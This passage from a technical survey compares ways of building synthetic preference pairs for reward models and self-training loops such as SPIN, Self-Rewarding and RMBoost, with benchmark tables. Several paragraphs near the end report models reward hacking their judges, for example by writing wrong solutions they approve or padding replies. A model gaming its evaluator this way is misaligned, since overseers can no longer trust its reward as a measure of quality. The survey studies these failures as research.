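Edited and deliberately worsened answers offer more direct evidence than fused ones, because several teams have trained explicit scorers on them. Some of these scorers are standard reward models, and others are judges, which are language models that read both answers, write out their reasoning and pick a winner. The most informative tests use judged pairs.

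### Writing the second answer to fit the label

Shen and colleagues compared RLCD with RLAIF while testing their own method, RMBoost. In RMBoost, a model writes one answer to a prompt. The procedure then picks a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second answer to match it. The prompt for the second answer includes the first answer and a list of quality aspects. For answering questions from Wikipedia passages, for example, the aspects are relevance and coherence, factuality and faithfulness, and completeness.

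The rewritten answer is always the preferred one in SynPO and CLAIR, but in RMBoost it is sometimes the rejected one. Recognising rewritten text in general therefore does not help a reward model trained on RMBoost data predict which answer is preferred. The model could still learn to distinguish the traces left by improving an answer from those left by deliberately worsening it.

Shen and colleagues tested the reward models on judged pairs from the three datasets. The accuracies for two small Google models, in percent, were:

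| Training pairs | Nano-1: questions | Nano-1: UltraFeedback | Nano-1: summaries | Nano-2: questions | Nano-2: UltraFeedback | Nano-2: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judged pairs | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| RLCD | 60.2 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 73.8 |
| RMBoost | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 60.6 | 79.3 | 73.4 |
| Judged pairs and RLCD | 64.1 | 88.7 | 76.6 | 66.8 | 93.8 | 81.3 |
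| Judged pairs and RMBoost | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 94.1 | 82.8 |

(UltraFeedback accuracies are high partly because these test pairs contrast the best and worst of four answers and have a clear gap in score.)

On their own, RMBoost's pairs were about as useful as RLCD's. Counting a third reward model, PaLM 2-XXS, RMBoost won four of nine comparisons, lost four and tied one. It also fell short of the original judged pairs every time, by 2 to 14 percentage points. When Shen and colleagues added RMBoost's pairs to the judged ones, it beat RLCD in eight of the nine comparisons and tied the other. The rise from 79.7% to 90.2% for Nano-1 probably reflects an unusually weak baseline, since the other two models passed 90% with judged pairs alone. In a pilot run with seven constructed pairs for every judged one, the constructed pairs made the reward model worse.

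Much of the benefit of the constructed pairs seems to come from the list of aspects. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list with a general request for a good or bad response, Nano-1's accuracy on the question-answering pairs fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with no constructed pairs.

They also checked the labels with a model judge and discarded the pairs where its choice differed from the label, which were about 25% of RMBoost's pairs and less than 5% of RLCD's. Skipping this check lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, so a fair number of doubtful labels seems to do the reward models little harm.

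But accuracy may not reveal all the effects of wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human-judged pairs after randomly swapping some of the labels. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so the models can't have learned the preference for longer answers from them. It presumably came from the models' starting weights or the way they process text. A recipe with many wrong labels could therefore produce a length bias even if its chosen and rejected answers were equally long.

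On the question-answering data, RMBoost's chosen answer was usually longer than the rejected one, as with RLCD. One likely reason is that the simplest way to make an answer less complete is to leave something out. The ratio of the two lengths was closer to the ratio in the judged pairs than it was for RLCD, and Shen and colleagues think this partly explains RMBoost's success. They may be right, but if people also tended to choose the longer answer in the judged pairs, overall accuracy cannot rule out that the reward model prefers longer answers, as with ALMoST.

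A later study shows that accurate labels don't guarantee a good reward model. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had Claude Sonnet 4 improve weak tutoring replies and worsen good ones. Most changes targeted a single aspect, such as locating the student's mistake or giving hints instead of the solution. Two annotators checked samples of the pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels. But three small reward models trained on 11,346 of these pairs agreed with people on only 68% to 69% of 414 test pairs.

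The test was harder than the training data because the two replies in most of its pairs were similar in quality. A general-purpose reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 64%. Models trained on pairs derived from human ratings of the replies scored 68% to 69%, the same as those trained on constructed pairs. Adding one group of constructed pairs to the pairs from human ratings raised the smallest model's score to 74%, but this was the best of many combinations that Petukhova and Kochmar tried on the same test pairs. The two larger models gained at most one point from the same additions.

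### Answering a slightly different question

Another way to get a worse answer is to have a model write a good answer to a different question. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge this way in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The language model Mixtral answers a user's prompt, which gives the chosen response. It then alters the prompt slightly and writes a good answer to the altered version, which becomes the rejected response. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, the rejected response might clearly explain how to get it out of a cotton shirt.

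Both responses are serious attempts by the same model, so they should differ less in style than an ordinary answer and a deliberately bad one. When Wang and colleagues asked for a bad answer instead, the trained judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, compared with about 84% when they altered the prompt.

To train the judge, they had a model compare the two responses up to 15 times. They kept one judgment whose verdict matched the recipe's label, along with its reasoning, and discarded the pair if no verdict matched. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct to reproduce the kept judgments. The new judge produced the judgments for the next round. They ran five rounds, starting each time from the original Llama model.

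This filter catches few wrong labels. A judge that agreed with a label only 20% of the time would still produce at least one matching verdict in 96% of cases. The filter then keeps the reasoning that supports the label, even if the label is wrong. In a training example that Wang and colleagues print, both responses correctly give the difference between 12,000 and 16,200 as 35%. In the judgment that was kept, the judge rates them equally on accuracy, relevance, clarity and use of the formula, but prefers one for using the phrase "percentage difference", which is a weak reason to think the answer is better.

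On RewardBench, the judge's overall score rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. (The starting figure includes a fifth group of test sets that the final figure leaves out. On the same four categories, the judge started at about 76%.) The table also shows a judge trained for four rounds on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings:

| Category | Before training | Altered prompts | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
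| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Chat Hard | 58.9 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 |

Chat Hard had the largest gain, but many of its pairs closely resemble the training data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes 226 of Chat Hard's 456 pairs from two parts of an earlier benchmark that use similar prompts. In those parts, the earlier benchmark, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), also creates the rejected responses by answering a related but different instruction. Chat Hard's gain is about 115 pairs, so these 226 could account for all of it.

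Resemblance explains only part of the result. One round of training on altered coding prompts lowered the Chat Hard score to 55.9%, while one round on altered reasoning prompts raised it to 70.6%. The gain in Safety seems to depend even less on how the pairs were made, since one round on pairs of right and wrong answers to school maths problems raised that score from 69.2% to 79.4%.

The judge stayed weak on RewardBench's Reasoning section, even though all its training prompts came from a reasoning category. Most of the pairs in that section contrast working code with buggy code, and the rest contrast correct and incorrect maths. The training recipe produces answers to the wrong question, so the judge had little practice at finding small errors, such as bugs, in answers to the right one. It was also still sensitive to the order of the responses, scoring 91.1% when the better one came second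 and 85.5% when it came first.

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, changed the altered-prompt recipe to make the preferred response harder to pick by style. They had GPT-4 answer the altered prompt and took the answer to the original prompt from a weaker model or an existing dataset. The rejected response therefore tends to look more polished, and a scorer that prefers polish will choose it. They also created rejected responses with planted errors and discarded any pair that two existing judges both got right.

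Adding 8,504 of these pairs to 268,000 judged ones improved a Llama-3-8B judge on every category Park and colleagues tested, including agreement with human comparisons. A reward model trained with the new pairs also improved, mainly on Chat Hard. Some of that improvement may again come from the new pairs resembling the test pairs, because Park and colleagues adapted their altered-prompt method from the benchmark that supplies those 226 pairs.

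### Edits by people

When people edit a model's response, the chosen version contains fewer of the model's habits and more signs of human writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) trained reward models for writing quality on 1,000 paragraphs by language models, each paired with a professional writer's edited version. The best reward model learned both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict quality scores from 1 to 10.

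They tested it on five sets of pairs, alongside Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. The accuracies in percent were:

| Test pairs | Source of the label | Writing reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning authors against AI imitations | The author always wins | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Short stories, mostly by AI | Expert rankings | 80.6 | 72.6 |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Expert rankings | 72.6 | 56.5 |
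| Award-winning authors against student imitations | The author always wins | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| AI creative writing from LM Arena | Votes by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 |

The detector reached 65.0% without assessing quality. Both systems were nearly perfect on the test comparing authors with AI imitations, so a reward model could score highly on it without recognising good writing. Excluding that test, the averages fall to 68% for the reward model and 56% for the detector. The remaining gap suggests that the reward model learned more than how to spot AI text.

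The comparison of authors with students is useful because people wrote both texts, but the preferred text is still defined by who wrote it. Versions of the reward model trained on the same edits scored anywhere from 36% to 67%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 68.7% with no special training.

The writing reward model predicted the public's votes no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these votes are noisy, and no system they tested reached 60% accuracy. But GPT-4o and a general-purpose reward model were both right about 55% of the time, so noise probably isn't the only reason. Professional writers and the public may like different things.

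A separate test with nine professional writers gives better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 AI-written drafts and had a model generate 20 edited versions of each. The writers ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The average rank was 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random edit and 1.58 for the top-scoring edit, where lower is better. Both edits came from the same model, so the reward model could not have succeeded just by telling human writing from AI writing. Its preferences matched the writers' 66% of the time overall and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point.

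Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the reward model on both short and long texts, which shows whether it works at different lengths. This doesn't control for length differences within a pair, so the model could still favour either the longer or the shorter text. In explaining the label for one training example, Claude praised the preferred paragraph partly for being shorter.

In a later experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues added labels based only on who wrote the text. They gave 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors a score of 10 and 80 paragraphs by published students a score of 7.5. The retrained model then gave new passages by award-winning authors a median of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for language models working from short prompts. They conclude that language models write poorly without good content to work from. That may be true, but they had trained the model on the assumption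 that award-winning authors always deserve full marks.

Meta also used people's edits when training Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared answers from two models, then improved some of the winners by editing them directly or prompting the model with feedback. Meta trained the reward model to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Annotators judged the chosen answer better than the rejected one, but the edited answer ranked first because it was made by improving the chosen one.

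The edited answer is preferred in both pairs it appears in, so a reward model could learn to predict the label from signs of editing, as in SynPO and CLAIR. The risk is probably smaller here, because many prompts had no edited answer and the edits did not all come from one model. An annotator who has just compared two answers should also have a good idea of what to fix.

Meta discarded pairs with similar responses. If it applied this filter to edited answers too, it removed the lightest edits, which are the least likely to introduce artifacts. Meta does not report how many answers the annotators edited, how much longer the edited versions were, or how accurate the reward model was. For images, Meta had a language model insert errors into good answers and used the damaged versions as rejected responses.

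### From constructed training pairs to judged test pairs

RMBoost has the clearest test of transfer, because all of its test pairs were judged. The writing reward model was tested on a mix of judged and constructed pairs, and Meta published no comparable test for Llama 3. Wang and colleagues tested their judge on two sets of human judgments as well as on RewardBench. Its agreement with people rose from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2, but only from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Both gains are much smaller than the 12-point gain on RewardBench.

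Meta researchers later found a similar pattern. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused 17,588 altered-prompt pairs and added 4,141 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Its judge, which plans its evaluation before comparing the answers, reached 93.9% on RewardBench. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about the same data but trained its judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label.

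| Test | What makes an answer better | 8B: before | 8B: after | 70B: before | 70B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Varies by category | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| FollowBenchEval | It meets every stated constraint | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| JudgeBench | It is correct | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE Correctness | It is correct | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | People voted for it | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

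J1's gains on JudgeBench are good evidence that constructed pairs can teach a judge more than to prefer longer answers. Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, and *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so preferring the longer answer would barely help. But JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval count a verdict only if the judge gets it right with the answers in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 to be consistent across orders, so some of the gain probably comes from that consistency rather than from better judgment.

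The 70B judge gained only 0.4 points on human votes. It may have learned little from the constructed pairs about what people prefer, but it also had little room to improve. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older human preference tests at 60% to 70%, because people often disagree. Even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored only 68.0% on PPE Preference. The 8B judge started lower and gained 3.9 points, but still scored well below the untrained 70B model.

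## Human answers and self-judged answers: SPIN and Self-Rewarding Language Models

Two papers from January 2024 train a language model over several rounds, mostly on its own answers. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) constructs each preference pair by choosing an answer from an existing dataset and rejecting the model's own. Self-Rewarding Language Models uses judged pairs, in which the model scores several of its own answers to a prompt and the best is preferred to the worst. Both train with DPO or something very close to it, so neither produces a separate explicit reward model.

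### SPIN rewards answers for looking like the dataset

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The old version answers prompts from an SFT dataset, and the new version learns to tell those answers from the dataset's own. The new version then takes the old one's place for the next round. If $\pi_t$ is the model after round $t$, the loss for the next round is

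$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_c\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_c$ is the dataset's answer and $y_r$ is an answer sampled from $\pi_t$. This is the DPO loss with the previous round's model as the reference and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. In the derivation, a response's score stands for the degree of belief that it came from the dataset and not from the model. The other recipes use the source of an answer as a stand-in for its quality, whereas recognising the source is SPIN's stated goal.

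That goal also determines when training stops. Suppose the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the dataset's. Then for any pair of answers A and B, either is equally likely to be the chosen one. If the model scores A two points higher, its loss is 0.13 when A is chosen and 2.13 when B is chosen, an average of 1.13. Scoring them equally gives a loss of 0.69, so the model does best by not changing. Chen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of loss functions. They also prove that while the distributions differ, whether in factual errors or in punctuation habits, there is some value of $\lambda$ for which the model can still lower its loss by changing.

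An example in the SPIN paper's appendix shows both kinds of difference. A user asks how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with growth nearby. The dataset's answer says it has no access to the latest data and writes "horsham" without a capital. Before SPIN, the model capitalised the name and referred to "given material" that the prompt didn't contain. After one round, it copied the disclaimer almost word for word and wrote "horsham", "west sussex, uk" and "novartis" in lower case. Both changes made the answer look more like the dataset's, but only the disclaimer was an improvement. By the third round, the model still opened with a disclaimer but then gave precise growth forecasts from a supposed 2019 report.

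In these experiments, SPIN's chosen answers were written by OpenAI's Turbo models, not humans, because they came from the UltraChat dataset. In practice, the chosen answer in each pair came from a stronger model than the rejected one.

### SPIN's gains by round

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same data, and from the second round on they also reused the previous round's pairs. The average is from the Open LLM Leaderboard:

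| Round | Average | Gain | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 0.19 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of the gain. Another pass of SFT on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, so the model learned something from the contrast with its own answers that it did not learn from further imitation. DPO on about 62,000 AI-judged pairs from UltraFeedback reached an average of 61.31, lower than SPIN's after two rounds. Running that DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.05.

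Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value after the second round and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 in the last round. Both adjustments make the model change less during training, so the gains would probably have shrunk even if the model could still improve.

*FormulaSPIN* (2026), which applies the method to spreadsheet formulas, gives better evidence of a plateau. On one test set, the share of formulas that matched the reference exactly rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four rounds, then stayed at about 69% for two more. By the end, 76.1% of the formulas the model generated for training were identical to the reference, and 88.3% gave the same result when run. So about half of the generated formulas that still differed from the reference gave the same result, and from those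 pairs the model could learn only how the reference was written.

SPIN can also get worse with further training. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that its average score fell after iteration 2. They attribute this to pairs in which the model's answer is identical to the dataset's. The two terms in the loss then cancel, and the loss for that pair is 0.69 whatever the model's weights are. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) makes the same argument. This explanation fits short formulas better than open-ended chat, where two long answers are rarely identical. The *SPACE* method classifies each answer separately as real or synthetic, which keeps training stable but trains the model even more explicitly to recognise an answer's source.

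Overshooting is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues show that the formula given earlier for the model that minimises the DPO loss also holds for SPIN, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If the model gives an answer half as often as it should, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 multiplies that answer's weight by about 1,000 instead of 2. The next round would push it far down again. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the weight rises by only 15%. Real training would produce much smaller swings, but in the same direction.

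### Letting the model score its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama 2 70B by SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. The researchers averaged each answer's scores and trained the next model with DPO, using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. The second model trained on 3,964 pairs and the third on 6,942.

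As with West-of-N, both answers in a pair come from the same model and prompt, so any unwanted pattern must come from how the model scores the answers.

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers only | | 65.1% | |
| Iteration 1 (SFT with judging examples) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
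| Iteration 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

(Judging accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the model's scores agree with human rankings. AlpacaEval counts length in characters.)

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues say that length may have contributed and do not report a length-controlled win rate. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote which. Later models did better there too, though people can also be swayed by length. The third model did slightly worse than the first on several benchmarks with fixed answers, including GSM8K, where the score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

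Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-ranked examples in the SFT stage. Two rounds of self-training added three points, even though they contained no new judging examples. But as with ALMoST, we can't rule out from overall accuracy that the model prefers longer answers.

The scoring instructions give a fourth point for answering "directly and comprehensively", which can favor longer responses, and a fifth for a response "without extraneous information", which can favor shorter ones. The model seems to have applied the fourth criterion more reliably than the fifth.

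### Meta-Rewarding and its length rule

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to improve both the model's answers and its judgments. The model still writes and scores answers, but it also compares pairs of its own judgments and trains on the ones it prefers. To stop answers from getting longer, they changed how they use the model's scores to choose pairs of answers for training.

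Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen response is the shortest one whose score is at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max}+\rho S_{\min}$. The rejected response is the longest one whose score is at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. If scores range from 2.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.1, any answer that scores at least 4.6 can be chosen, so a 1,700-character answer that scores 4.6 would be chosen over a 2,600-character answer that scores 4.8. Setting $\rho$ to zero turns the rule off.

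They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds, with and without the training on judgments, and used the length rule in both cases:

| Round | Self-Rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Self-Rewarding: length | Meta-Rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Meta-Rewarding: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, after SFT on judging | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
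| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

The original Llama model scored 22.9%. Answer length barely changed in either run, so a model can improve by using its own judgments without writing longer answers, at least as judged by GPT-4.

Wu and colleagues say that picking pairs by score alone leads to a "length explosion". Their own test of this is limited, because they turned the rule off only in the last round. For Self-Rewarding, they then got these results from the same third-round model:

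| Setting in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 4 | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| $\rho=0$ (no rule) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho=0.3$ | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |

Without the rule, answers grew by 5% in one round. The raw win rate rose and the corrected one fell slightly, so this round made answers longer but not measurably better. With the strictest setting, the raw rate dropped by 2.6 points while the corrected rate rose, which shows how strongly length affects GPT-4's raw verdicts. For Meta-Rewarding, answers reached 2,212 characters without the rule, and keeping them near 2,000 required a $\rho$ of 0.4.

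### Length growth under constructed and judged labels

The most direct comparison of the two loops comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran both on Llama3.1-8B for four rounds, with about 5,000 prompts in each, and had GPT-4o judge the results on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Round | SPIN: length-controlled win rate | SPIN: length | Self-Rewarding: length-controlled win rate | Self-Rewarding: length |
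|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.7% | 1,324 | 8.7% | 1,324 |
| 1 | 5.6% | 1,712 | 13.3% | 1,567 |
| 2 | 7.1% | 1,150 | 17.0% | 1,789 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1,705 | 17.5% | 1,865 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1,404 | 19.9% | 1,882 |

Answers grew steadily longer with the self-judged labels, by 42% over four rounds. With SPIN, their length went up and down and ended only 6% above the start. Length would alternate this way if each round overshot its target, but the results don't establish that. SPIN pulls answers toward the style of the dataset, so whether they get longer depends on how long the dataset's answers are. Here, the model had already gone through SFT on answers from the same collection.

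Longer answers after training on constructed pairs therefore don't prove that the recipe for constructing them caused the lengthening. Training on judged labels can also lengthen answers, as it did in Park and colleagues' DPO experiment on human-judged dialogues. In the SynPO experiments, both SynPO and the Self-Rewarding baseline ended with raw win rates above their length-controlled ones. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an extreme case. After three rounds of ordinary DPO on preferences between the model's own answers, the average answer had reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw one.

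To show that a recipe adds length, a study needs a judged baseline with the same prompts, starting model and number of rounds. Ideally, the baseline would also use the same answers, with only the labels changed. The recipe's effect is how much faster answers lengthen under its labels than under the baseline's. Few studies of constructed pairs report this comparison.

It is also unclear why training loops with a judge lengthen answers so readily. The obvious explanation is that the judge scores long answers higher. *AIPO* (2024) suggests that answers sampled from one model are also so similar that DPO learns poorly from them, and the model drifts toward long, uninformative text.

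Wang and colleagues also found that the chosen and rejected responses became more alike over the Self-Rewarding rounds. The gap between their scores, as measured with GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold, and growth in length slowed too. To counter this, they take the rejected response from the initial model whenever that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst. This gave a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% after two rounds, compared with 19.9% for Self-Rewarding after four.

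This remedy brings back part of the problem with constructed pairs. From the second round on, the chosen response never comes from the initial model, but the rejected one still can, so signs of later training help predict which response was chosen. Answers grew to 2,063 characters, and the raw win rate (29.4%) rose above the corrected one. The larger quality gap probably explains much of the improvement, but it would be worth testing these pairs for signs of which model wrote each answer.

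### When self-judging drifts

A judge that keeps learning can also get worse. In Meta-Rewarding, when the model compared two of its own judgments, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score it gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. Its agreement with human rankings improved only temporarily, and Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

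In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate a model's judgments must be for the loop to work. They ran three rounds of Self-Rewarding on safety prompts and used GPT-5 to check both the model's answers and its verdicts. Three models improved or held steady. For the fourth and weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% and agreement with GPT-5 from 71.8% to 44.4%.

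They then took Llama-3.1-8B, one of the stable models, and deliberately flipped some of its correct verdicts:

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (nothing flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

A further control separates the harm done by wrong labels from the harm done by the loop. Zhu and colleagues gave two runs the same first update, then let the judge keep changing in one and froze it in the other. When initial agreement was 72.1%, quality fell another 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 with the frozen one. When initial agreement was 17.0%, it fell another 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Most of the later damage therefore came from the model becoming a worse judge as its answers got worse.

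Constructed labels avoid this failure because the rule that sets them never changes. SPIN treats the dataset answer as the chosen one in every round, no matter how the model would judge it. But the rule's mistakes are never corrected either. They also tend to follow a pattern, such as always favouring the more heavily formatted answer, whereas Zhu and colleagues flipped verdicts at random. A frozen rule with a consistent bias could therefore do more harm than their frozen judge did.

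How the model judges itself also matters. *CREAM* (2024) compares a prompted judge with the model's own implicit reward, using Llama-3. After two rounds with the prompted judge, accuracy was below its starting level on four of five benchmarks, including OpenBookQA, a science test, where it fell from 86.4% to 80.2%. With the implicit reward, accuracy on the same four benchmarks ended slightly above its starting level, although most scores slipped in the second round.

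Longer training can expose weaknesses that a few rounds do not. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own evaluations became more accurate at first. Much later, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

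In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained with a separate 3-billion-parameter judge learned to exploit it in several ways. The model wrote overlong replies, repeated earlier turns and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Adding a reward term for length led to other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was not used in training.

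Some drift may come from how the rounds are chained, whatever the source of the labels. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated DPO on models with a planted trait, such as a tendency to talk about luck or bliss. The luck and bliss traits grew stronger in most settings, and sometimes became extreme, when each round started from the previous round's model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the initial model. SPIN and Self-Rewarding both continue from the previous model, while SynPO restarts, so SynPO may be less prone to this build-up. Sentences became much shorter in these DPO runs, so length can drift in either direction.

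## Larger model over smaller model: the delta learning experiments and Olmo 3

The best evidence that constructed pairs can teach quality comes from one of the simplest recipes, in which a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer the same prompt and the larger model's answer is labeled chosen. ALMoST used model size as one of several ranking rules. Geng and colleagues used it alone, took their answers from models too weak to be worth imitating, and ran controls that most studies of refined or edited answers lack. They trained language models directly on the pairs, mostly with DPO, as did the two later studies below, so the results are only indirect evidence about explicit reward models.

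### The delta learning hypothesis

The idea grew out of an experiment in which Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback's judged pairs and removed every answer by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with a worse one, unexpectedly raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

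Their delta learning hypothesis generalises this. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and take pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ in which $\mu(x,y_c)>\mu(x,y_r)$. According to the hypothesis, there are natural pairs of this kind where the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, so SFT on it does not help, but preference training on the pair makes the model better than the chosen response. The quality gap gives the model a direction to move in, and the model can move past both responses in that direction.

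### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. To make its preference data, the developers collected answers from many models with up to 72 billion parameters, had GPT-4o score them, and paired the best answer with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write all the rejected ones, without scoring any of them. Writing the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

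| Training pairs | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |
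| *For comparison: Qwen 3B itself* | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |

(MATH is a set of competition problems. The 63.4 is the best of five training runs with different random seeds, a practice Geng and colleagues took over from Tülu 3.)

About a third of the gain from the Qwen 3B pairs comes from AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model picks the winner. With AlpacaEval excluded, the average rises from 61.7 to 66.1, and training on the original judged pairs also gives 66.1, so the tie with Tülu 3 does not depend on the GPT-4 judge. The same recipe raised a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for training on that model's own judged pairs.

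Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen answers, scores twice as high on MATH as the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the gain there could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval is a better test of the hypothesis because Qwen 3B follows instructions worse than the starting model, yet training on its answers added 7.3 points. Similarly, Llama 3B is slightly worse than the starting model at GSM8K, yet training on its pairs added 5.5 points.

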